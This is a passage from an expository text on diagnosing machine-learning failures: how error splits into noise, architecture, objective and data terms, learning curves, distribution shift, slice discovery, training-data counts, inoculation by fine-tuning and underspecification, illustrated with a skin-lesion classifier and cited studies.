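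The split also depends on the order of the steps. The formula restricts the family first and changes the objective second. An analyst could instead start with an unrestricted predictor under the training objective. If doctors' biopsy habits varied with skin colour, this predictor would reproduce them and might err on 12% of cases. The best model in the family under J still errs on 9%, so the sum becomes 3 + 9 − 3 + 11. The objective now accounts for nine points instead of four, and the architecture's limits seem to reduce the error by three. That benefit may be real. In the mislabelling experiment that Jones and Glocker report, classifiers that could not tell two groups of patients apart avoided most of the damage from biased labels. Both sums are correct, so how much of the error is due to the objective depends on what else the analyst holds fixed.

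Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) faced the same choice with 169 image models in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*. Each model consisted of an encoder, trained mostly on unlabelled pictures, and a simple probe trained to classify the encoder's output. They chose the order whose terms were easiest to estimate and used stand-ins for the ideal models. For instance, they estimated the lowest error an architecture could reach by the training error of a model with the same architecture trained on labelled data. By this estimate, the architecture's share of the error was negligible, and the largest share in recent models came from training the probe on a limited sample.

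Because a probe with fewer inputs needs fewer examples, the researchers responded to that diagnosis by cutting one encoder's output from 1,536 numbers to 384. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labelled pictures per class, and fell only from 77.3% to 77.0% with the full dataset. Rough estimates can therefore be good enough to act on. But these estimators require the probe's training data to be part of the encoder's training data, so they can't be used in many cases where the deployment distribution differs from the training data.

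The last term of the formula can be negative, because h_J is the best model for the training objective, and a model that scores worse on that objective may do better at the real task. If the developers had stopped training before the classifier learned which patients doctors tend not to biopsy, it might err on 7% of cases, against 9% for h_J. The last term would then be −2 percentage points, and more data or longer training could make the classifier worse. A team can check for this problem by measuring both the objective score and the true error on fresh deployment cases during training. If the objective score improves while the true error rises, the objective is the cause. The two terms before the last one cannot be negative, because f∗ is the best predictor of all and h_R is the best in its family.

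### Training, held-out and deployment error

Most teams begin with three error rates they can measure. Suppose the skin classifier is wrong on 2% of its training photographs, 8% of held-out photographs and 20% of the photographs it receives after deployment.

A high training error would suggest that the architecture is too limited, that training did not find the best model the architecture allows, or that the inputs do not determine the labels. The six-point gap between training and held-out error suggests that there are too few examples for a model this flexible. The 12-point gap between held-out and deployment error suggests that the clinic's photographs differ from the hospital's. Most teams would investigate this second gap first.

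These readings are only approximate. A flexible network can memorise its training labels, so a training error of 2% doesn't show that the photographs contain enough information (in the example, even the best predictor errs on 3% of deployment cases). If the team scored the held-out photographs against biopsies and the deployment cases against pathology results, the 12-point gap may also come partly from that difference in scoring. Scoring the deployment cases both ways would show how much of the gap it explains. If the team used biopsies throughout, a bad proxy would not show up in any of the three numbers. Likewise, if a hospital program predicts patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they are, scoring it only against costs would not reveal a bad proxy.

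### Learning curves

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, define it as the expected error of models trained on random samples of size n. In practice a team trains on, say, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of its data, repeats this with different samples, and fits a formula to the averages:

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

Here α and β describe the part of the error that shrinks with more data, and δ is the error that remains however much data is added. If the skin classifier's 11 points were all due to sample size and β were 0.5, four times as many photographs would halve them, for a total error of 14.5%. A hundred times as many would bring the total to 10.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 9%.

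The floor contains the noise, the representational limit and the misspecified objective. It may also contain a data gap, because the curve only measures the effect of adding data from the same source. If the hospital treats no dark-skinned patients, the classifier's error in the clinic will level off no matter how many of the hospital's photographs the team adds. A flat curve is good evidence against buying more of the same data, but it doesn't rule out a need for different data.

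The height of the floor is harder to establish than the slope. Developers of language models rely on a similar formula to plan training runs:

loss = E + A₁N^(−α₁) + A₂D^(−α₂)

The formula has a floor, E, a term for limited model size that depends on the number of parameters, N, and a term for limited data that depends on the amount of training text, D. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and found other curves that matched the results at least as well as the standard fit. These curves gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Skaling* (2026) traces much of the problem to E, which the data constrain only weakly, so the other coefficients shift to compensate for errors in it. It proposes fitting the differences between pairs of runs, where E cancels, and working out E afterwards.

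Published error bars can understate this uncertainty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-examined the best-known fit of this formula, from 2022, and found confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while the original team probably ran fewer than 500. A fitted floor should therefore come with the range of floors that fit about equally well. For many small datasets, that range will be too wide to distinguish a 3% floor from a 9% one.

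In Yan and colleagues' database of mostly small, spreadsheet-like datasets, about 14% of learning curves significantly broke the assumed pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 27.9% for a simple neural network and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. In some of these curves, the error rises to a peak and then falls again, so a team that stops adding data when its results get worse may be stopping too early.

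### Why one group gets more errors than another

Learning curves are one of the main tools in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, in which Chen, Johansson and Sontag split the difference in error between two groups. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different random samples and taking a majority vote on each case. For each group, they then define three quantities:

- Noise is the error that remains for the best possible predictor from the available inputs.
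- Bias is the error of the majority vote, compared with that best predictor.
- Variance is how often the individual models disagree with the majority vote.

A group's expected error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, with some weights, and the gap between two groups is the absolute value of

(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)

The weights matter for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a mole is certainly malignant, and 70 of 100 trained models call it benign. The majority vote is wrong, so the bias is 1. The variance is 0.3, and its weight is −1 because the 30 dissenting models are right. The expected error is therefore 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

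Each term implies a different repair. A difference in bias between groups calls for another model family, usually a more flexible one that can fit both groups. A difference in variance calls for more examples, and a difference in noise calls for new measurements. These differences can also cancel out, so two groups with equal error rates may still need different repairs.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that bias in this sense is similar but not identical to the representational term in the formula above. The representational term depends on the best model in the family, while bias depends on the models the learning procedure typically produces. A procedure that consistently fails to find a good model has high bias even if the architecture could express one, and in that case changing the training method might be enough to fix the problem.

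#### What unequal noise implies

Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, the only ways to equalize their errors are to add new information or make the model worse. For the errors to be equal, differences in bias and variance must exactly offset the difference in noise. The best predictor has no bias or variance, so it cannot offset that difference.

Suppose the best predictor from a photograph is wrong for 5% of light-skinned patients and 12% of dark-skinned patients. A team that wants equal error rates without a new measurement has to raise the error rate for light-skinned patients by seven points, or otherwise depart from the best predictor. A new measurement that reduced the 12% could close the gap without harming anyone.

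The trade-off applies only to a model that is already close to the best predictor, and few are, so it does not imply that unequal error is inevitable in a given system. If the deployed classifier has error rates of 15% for one group and 30% for the other, both rates can be reduced before noise limits further improvement.

#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a model used census data to predict whether each of 32,561 people earned over $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between women and men in missed high earners shrank by 40%. From fitted curves, they estimated that with unlimited data the gaps would be about 4 points for missed high earners and 8 points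 for false alarms. The false-alarm gap was already about 8 points, so more data would narrow only the gap in missed high earners.

They then tried to estimate the noise directly. A method based on each person's nearest neighbours in the data put it between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, which suggests a real difference. But another standard method put it between 0.1% and 4% for men, which doesn't overlap with the first range. Both methods gave higher estimates for men, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

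In their search for a missing measurement, Chen and colleagues found a large gap among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that "manager" may be too coarse a category for predicting women's pay and that recording the type of manager could help, but they did not test this.

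The second experiment predicted deaths in hospital from the notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%. A shortage of examples therefore cannot fully explain the differences in error. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "other". More training data did not seem to reduce the error for every group of cancer patients, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

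The third used 13,244 book reviews to predict star ratings from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. When the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. This is the clearest of the three diagnoses because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured how the gap changed. Their curve-fitting evidence is weaker because it puts the error floors at 0.0011 and 0.0013, which would mean that a review's text determines its star rating almost perfectly.

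All three experiments use the recorded labels as ground truth. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis, so their method has no counterpart to the objective term. If a hospital diagnoses one group late, the three terms could be equal across groups even though the model reproduces the delay.

### When a model gets worse in a new place

When a model works well in one place and poorly in another, investigators can compare the data from both. The inputs may differ, as when the second clinic sees older patients, or the relation between input and label may differ, so that the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

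Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two by looking at inputs that are common in both places. They train a classifier to guess where each input came from, and give the most weight to inputs that it cannot place. The weighted mix is a shared population S. The drop in performance is then the sum of three changes:

1. The model's error on S minus its error on the training population, both with the training labels. This is large if the new place has more of the cases that were already hard.
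2. The error on S with the new place's labels minus the error on S with the training labels. This is the effect of a changed relation.
3. The error on the new population minus the error on S, both with the new labels. This is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

The researchers tested the method on faults they had created. In one test, they left education out of the data used to train a model to predict employment in West Virginia. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment, because people who looked alike in the data had different levels of education in the two states. After the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

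In another test, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the method pointed to unfamiliar inputs. Training on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, the method attributed more of the drop in accuracy to hard but familiar cases. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

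Outside such tests, a changed relation is ambiguous. If Maryland had defined employment differently, the second term would also have been large, and education would not have helped. A changed relation does rule out reweighting as a simple fix. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) notes that when language models stand in for consumers in market research, reweighting can correct a panel with too many young shoppers, but not a model that overstates how much young shoppers want to buy.

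A repair can also move error from one term to another. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to represent old and new satellite images similarly. The method reduced the error from changed inputs, but the relation between the network's internal features and the correct labels became less stable. Overall, the network did no better on new images than an ordinary one.

The comparison cannot be made for inputs that never occurred in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that the usual measure of change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is undefined there, because there is no old relation to compare with. Cai and colleagues' method attributes all the extra error on such inputs to the change in inputs. That is reasonable for deciding where to collect data, but the new examples may reveal that the inputs also lack a needed measurement.

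#### Averaging over the possible orders

With more than two changes, the order of the steps becomes a serious problem. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) deal with it by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. For an example with just two changes, suppose an older population alone would add 2 points of error, a new laboratory test alone would add 1, and the two together add 7. If age changes first, it accounts for 2 points and the test for 5. If the test changes first, it accounts for 1 point and age for 6. The averages are 4 for age and 3 for the test, which add up to 7. This divides the effect of the interaction fairly, but it is still a convention.

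The method also needs a diagram of which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which performance drops by the same amount whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, but the correct attribution differs. Data alone is generally not enough to determine which diagram is right, so somebody has to supply that knowledge.

The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. To create a known fault, they had removed many older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the performance loss to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the loss by 36.6%. The two figures need not match, because the attribution describes the old model and retraining produces a new one. The repair also worked better than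 retraining on both regions' data or on the 250 available Southern patients alone. These results support using the attribution to choose a repair, but not to predict exactly how much the repair will help.

#### Subgroups and faulty records

An average can hide opposite changes in different groups. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore test whether performance has dropped sharply in any sizeable subgroup, and then which variables could explain the drop. They applied this to a model that predicts hospital readmission, whose accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. In one subgroup, which made up about 42% of patients at the second hospital, a change in inputs lowered accuracy by 15.4 points.

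The number of emergency visits best explained the loss, and it appeared under both changed inputs and a changed relation. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the variable meant something different in the two hospitals, and they found that the hospitals extracted it from their records in different ways. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer detected a significant loss from changed inputs in any subgroup. A team that had concluded only that the patients were different might have paid for new training data instead of correcting the database query.

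Such faults are harder to find when the true outcomes arrive late or never, because the team can see that the inputs have changed but not whether the model's performance has dropped. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose recreating the observed change on older data with known labels. The same change in the inputs can come from a new population or from a fault in the data pipeline, so they model the two separately. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this generally improved their estimates of both the model's current performance and the gain from repairing the pipeline.

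## Testing for missing data

An error decomposition can attribute most of a system's failures to its data without identifying which examples are missing. To identify them, an investigator has to find which inputs fail, count similar ones in the training data, and train the model on a few of the failing inputs to see whether the failure goes away. The clinic with the skin classifier knew to compare light and dark skin, but often nobody knows in advance which groups to compare.

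### Finding the failure slice

If every photograph came with the patient's skin colour and age and the camera used, researchers could find the failing group by comparing error rates between groups. Most image collections lack this information, so researchers have developed slice-discovery methods, which search for groups of similar inputs with many errors.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is one of the best-known methods for finding groups of images that a model gets wrong. A separate network, trained on pictures and their captions, turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups images that are alike in content, true label and the model's prediction. One group might be pictures of empty sky that the model labelled "bird". Domino compares each group with thousands of phrases and returns the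 closest one as a description.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known failing group, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers had created the failures by making a group rare in the training data, tying the label to an irrelevant object, or corrupting some of the group's labels. Only the first of these creates a data gap. Domino's output is a set of inputs with a high error rate whichever way the failure was created, so an investigator can use it to see where the model fails but not why.

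In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested these methods on models whose every weakness they knew. Their tool, SpotCheck, generates simple pictures of shapes. They trained models to detect squares but mislabelled certain pictures, such as those with both a square and a circle, so that each model failed on one to three known groups. Across 100 models, their own method, PlaneSpot, found 88% of the groups on average, compared with 64% for Domino. On real photographs the figures were 48% and 38%, even though they had relaxed their criteria for success.

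Every method did worse when a model had several failing groups, often because it merged two of them into one. That would be a serious mistake in the clinic. If the skin classifier fails on dark skin and also on blurred photographs, a merged group might lead the team to collect blurred photographs of dark skin. Plumb and colleagues also caution that failures deliberately created with wrong labels may differ from natural ones.

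Somebody still has to look at the images and decide what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer-science students to do this for an object detector, then checked the students' descriptions on a new sample of matching images. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for a random selection of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

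Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown matched the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, against 61% of all descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. Because the methods look for errors, they can return an unrepresentative sample. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes the model appear to fail on all such pictures. A team should therefore measure the error rate on new images that fit the description before it pays for more of them. *GH-ESD* (2025) includes a similar check. It uses a language model to propose explanations, then tests each one statistically against the errors.

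*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify why a model fails on a group, as well as which group it fails on. It uses models that first predict concepts a person can name, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the label from those concepts. If the concepts are right and the label is wrong, that combination of concepts was probably rare in training. In a set of celebrity portraits, for example, the model got the concepts right for some blond men but misjudged their sex. About 1.5% of the men had blond hair without a big nose, compared with 22% of the women.

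If a model gets a concept wrong, the failure starts before the final prediction. In a set of bird pictures, the model mistook a group of land birds for waterbirds after misjudging their size as medium, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The water in the background seems a less likely explanation, because the model got about 80% of land birds on water right. On four datasets with known failing groups, between 78% and 100% of the images CB-SLICE ranked as most typical of a group belonged to it, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. However, CB-SLICE requires labels for every relevant concept, and a team that had those could already have found many failing groups by arithmetic.

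For language models, the content of a task may be a poor guide to what fails. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped 1,253 difficult tasks and found that the pattern of failures across 18 models was more informative than the wording of the tasks. The groups still overlapped heavily, with a separation score of about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Outsiders who can only send queries to a model can also find some faults. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried each of 24 medical risk models with planted flaws three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional script found all 24 flaws, but it relied on a list of established risk factors to find the reversed ones. These results are weak evidence of how well either method would find other kinds of flaws.

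### Counting examples in the training data

Once investigators can describe the failing group, they can count its members in the training data. If dark skin appears in 2% of the hospital's photographs and 30% of the clinic's, a data gap is plausible. If it appears in 30% of both, a shortage of dark skin is unlikely to be the cause, though a narrower group, such as melanomas on dark skin, may still be rare.

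Counting is harder with language models, because their training text is vast and can state one fact in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The accuracy of BLOOM, then one of the largest open models, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the whole trend were causal, doubling the documents about an obscure fact would raise accuracy on questions about it by only about three points.

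Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. However, human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is only partial evidence against that explanation, because the people could read the relevant passage and the models could not.

A stronger test removes the relevant documents and retrains the model. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a standard web collection, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original collection, but changed little on questions that had few, because the original model had seldom answered those correctly anyway. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had less training overall. A third model, trained after deleting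 the same amount of unrelated text, would have shown how much of the drop came from losing the relevant documents.

The experiment is evidence that the documents were necessary for facts the model knew. It is weaker evidence that extra documents would have taught it the facts it didn't know, which is what a team diagnosing a data gap wants to know.

The counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the matching documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. They also discarded questions with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant that their software had failed to recognise a name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) discards them for the same reason. But zero is the count that matters most when looking for missing data, so an investigator who finds one should search for other names and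 spellings by hand before concluding that the training data lacked the fact.

Comparing several models does not replace counting how often a fact appears in their training data. Models that all fail on the same fact may share a gap in their data rather than a limit of their architecture. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that the same facts tended to be common in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

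The pattern is similar for images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) finds that models trained on pictures and captions need exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal gain in accuracy. Average accuracy was lowest for concepts with no examples.

#### What open training data allow

The makers of leading commercial models do not publish their training data. Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate counts for GPT-3's training data by scaling up counts from a public collection. Researchers who want exact records therefore often use OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers released the training text and recipe.

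*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used those records to sort wrong answers by whether the model had met the relevant text in training. The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the source text was in its training data, and about 44% when the questions concerned later events. This gap is partly an artefact of how the questions were selected. To remove questions the models might have answered from earlier knowledge, *LUMOS* kept only those that three OLMo 2 models had failed in all 11 open-ended attempts, which by design lowers the score on unseen material.

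Wrong answers on text the model had seen are more useful for diagnosis, because a complete absence of data cannot explain them. Investigators can also search the data from later stages of training, which may contain the missing examples. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions to matching phrases in its training data. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from the first stage of training, while for answers in other languages a larger share came from later stages. A matching phrase shows that the text was in the training data, but the model may not have relied on it.

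Other projects make the counting part of training. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a collection of 3.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with 400 million mentions of people, places and things already marked. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts how often each fact appears in a collection, then trains several different models on that collection. If a fact appeared equally often in two models' training data and only one model learned it, its frequency cannot explain the difference.

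An open recipe also lets researchers repeat training from the start. The first public version of the smallest OLMo 2 model had already been trained on about 3 billion tokens, so *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reran the training up to that point. Even at this early stage, the model relied on a shortcut based on frequency when comparing, for example, the areas of two countries. A model can therefore make errors about a rare country either because its training data contained too little about that country or because the model uses rarity itself as a clue to the answer.

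#### Rare facts that the model has stored

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. Later models have done much better than this implied, and their remaining errors are often failures to recall facts they have stored. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11% or 12% when allowed to reason first. Recall failures made up over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

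Recall was still worse for less popular facts, so frequency correlates with accuracy even though few of the facts are missing. More documents might make a stored fact easier to recall, but letting the model reason also does this and needs no new data. A team therefore cannot determine which repair it needs from a low document count alone.

### Training on a few of the failures

Inoculation tests a suspected data gap directly, by giving the model some of what it may have lacked. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, introduced the method to interpret "challenge" sets, which are collections of examples built to make a model fail. It has three steps:

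1. Train the model as usual, then measure its accuracy on the original held-out test and on the challenge set.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, until accuracy on separate original data has stopped improving for five passes.
3. Measure both accuracies again, using challenge examples that the model has not trained on.

If the model now does well on both tests, Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a more basic weakness. If the score on the original test falls, the new examples conflict with the old ones, perhaps because the mix of labels is different.

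They tried this on two tasks. In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In reading comprehension, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. Large pretrained language models have since replaced small networks like the ones they tested, so the results are mainly useful for judging the method.

| Challenge | How the examples differ | After further training |
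|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The second sentence ends with "and true is true" | Gap almost closes, original score holds |
| Negation | The second sentence ends with "and false is not true" | Gap almost closes, original score holds |
| Spelling errors | Some words are misspelled | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | The first sentence ends with "and true is true" five times | Little change in either score |
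| Numerical reasoning | The sentences compare quantities | Gap closes, original score falls |
| Misleading sentence | The passage ends with a sentence that resembles the question | About 60% of the gap closes, original score falls |

For word overlap and negation, one of the models, ESIM, needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set. Liu and colleagues reasonably infer that the model could already handle the language but had never seen such odd endings. The length test is less informative because ESIM scored only 2.5 percentage points below its original score, leaving little to recover.

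### When recovery is misleading

On the numerical test, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples. It is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't have to. They wrote three rules that ignore the numbers:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This gets 1,235 examples right.
- If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This gets 2,532 of 2,664 right.
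- Otherwise, answer "follows". This gets 2,466 of 3,697 right.

Together the rules are correct on 6,233 of 7,596 examples, or 82%. The model may have recovered by learning similar rules. If so, the test revealed a spurious feature of the challenge set and did not show whether the model can handle numbers. The drop on the original test fits this explanation, because the rules do not work on ordinary sentences.

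The reading-comprehension result has the same weakness. The misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can improve by ignoring the end of the passage. To check for this, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, designed a test that shuffles the sentences of each passage after the inoculation. A model that has learned to recognise misleading sentences should do about as well as before, while one that has learned to skip the last sentence should do worse.

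The clean recoveries are also open to doubt. Every word-overlap example ends with the same four words, so 100 examples may teach a model to ignore that phrase but leave it just as easily misled by other kinds of repetition. Testing it on endings worded differently would settle the question. A later experiment with a pretrained model has a similar problem. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, put misleading words such as "nobody" in front of the second sentence. Where the second sentence followed from the first, accuracy fell from 90% to 26%. Further training on 6,000 examples, half of them with such words, brought it back to 90%, with little loss on ordinary sentences. But the training and test words came from the same search, so the model may have learned to discount a short list of words.

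Recovery can also hide a bad label, such as "biopsied" standing in for "malignant" in the skin classifier. Suppose a team collects 100 melanomas that the classifier missed on dark skin, labels them from pathology reports, and trains on them. The classifier improves because of the better labels, but the team concludes that the training set had too few photographs of dark skin. The team can check this by repeating the test with new photographs labelled in the old way. If the classifier then fails to improve, the shortage of photographs was not the main problem.

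### When failure to recover is misleading

Liu and colleagues tested two models on spelling errors, along with a version of ESIM that could read individual letters, and all three barely improved. They took this as a sign of a weakness in the models. But they used at most 1,000 examples, and a word can be misspelled in many ways, so the models may have needed far more. If a learning curve for the challenge examples showed accuracy still rising slowly at 1,000, the architecture may not be at fault.

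Poor optimisation may also explain a failure to recover. Small training steps may leave the model close to where it started, while large ones may erase what it had learned. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues tried several step sizes and reported the result from the one that worked best on the challenge set. This makes a failure to recover more convincing, but it also makes successful recoveries look slightly better than they would in practice.

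The original training data may also keep a model relying on an old shortcut. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of RoBERTa, then a leading pretrained model, on whether a statement follows from a table. The model often ignored the relevant rows and relied on the wording of the statement. Inoculation did not fix this, and it lowered overall performance. A limit of the architecture could explain the result, but so could the data, because a model that saw only the statements still got about 60% of answers right on the standard test. A few examples that penalise the shortcut may not be enough while the original examples still reward it. Training from scratch on data without the shortcut would be a better test of the architecture.

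A missing measurement would also prevent the model from recovering the right answer, and the failure would look like a weakness in the model. A useful first check is to give an expert exactly the same input and see whether they can find the right answer.

Inoculation works best when the failing cases share a rule or pattern. It is less useful for isolated facts. Training a model on Dante's birthplace teaches it nothing about another poet's, so recovery would show only that the model can memorise one more fact.

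### Whether the examples were enough to learn from

Both kinds of misreading raise the question of whether the training data contained enough information for any learner to find the right rule. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of a model is fair only if the training data contained that information. If they didn't, we can't infer anything about the architecture from a failure on the test.

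They define fairness precisely for tasks where the right answer comes from a known series of small steps. For example, a system can judge how two sentences are related by comparing their matching words and then combining the results according to words such as "every" and "not". A training set is fair if it demonstrates each step on every input that the step will receive in the test, even if it doesn't contain every whole sentence. A learner that knew the steps could memorise each one separately and get every new sentence right.

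Geiger and colleagues built artificial sets of sentences that met this condition, and standard neural networks still failed on some of the new combinations. Only models designed to compare the two sentences piece by piece did well, though they also made mistakes. Because the training data were designed to be sufficient, missing examples cannot fully explain the failures.

That conclusion is limited because the learner that is certain to succeed already has the steps built in. An ordinary network has to learn them, and other rules may fit the same training examples equally well. More varied examples might rule those out, so extra data could still help. There is also no agreed list of steps for recognising a melanoma, so nobody can prove that a set of skin photographs is fair. The idea is still a useful check before blaming the architecture. If a classifier fails on dark skin in poor light,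 the team should first make sure that its training data included plenty of photographs of dark skin and plenty taken in poor light.

### Changing the data and nothing else

The most convincing evidence comes from training several models that differ in one respect at a time. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a good case for this method because it differed from earlier image classifiers in many ways. It learned from pictures and captions collected from the internet, and it lost far less accuracy than those classifiers when researchers tested it on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches.

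In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the mix of images, the use of captions in training, the use of written descriptions at test time, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the text that people had originally posted with many of the pictures in ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs used to train most earlier classifiers. They then trained a model in CLIP's way on these images and their text, and it was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They found that the more diverse mix of training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

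Many people would have guessed the opposite, since the captions were the most conspicuous novelty. The result is of limited use as a guide to repairs, because "a more diverse mix" covers many differences between two collections and the experiments do not identify which pictures mattered. Fang and colleagues could also train their models many times, which few teams can afford to do with a large commercial system.

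## Retraining with different random seeds: when the data leave the answer open

The CLIP experiments isolated one ingredient of training by holding the others fixed. An investigator can also hold the data, architecture and objective fixed and change only the random seed, a number that usually determines the model's initial parameter values and the order of the training examples. If two copies trained from different seeds behave differently in use, the data, architecture and objective did not fully determine how the model would behave.

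In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a test for underspecification, which they found in every application they examined.

### Structural and underspecified failures

The test is meant to separate underspecification from structural failure, in which a model can get the best held-out score only by learning something that does not work in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. If the doctors knew things that the photographs do not show, the ink adds information, and a classifier that ignores it will score worse on held-out photographs from the same hospital. Every well-trained copy will then use the ink and do badly in a clinic where nobody has marked the moles.

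If the mole alone is enough for a correct diagnosis, a classifier doesn't need the ink, as with the rulers in the earlier example, and some copies may do well in the clinic while others do badly. As a rule of thumb, such differences suggest that the training setup left the behaviour open, whereas the same failure in every copy suggests a structural conflict between training and use.

### The epidemic example

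Underspecification can occur even in a model with two parameters. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. Its equation for the infectious group is

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately.

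| Transmission rate β | Infectious days D | Early daily growth, β − 1/D | New infections per early case, βD | Share infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
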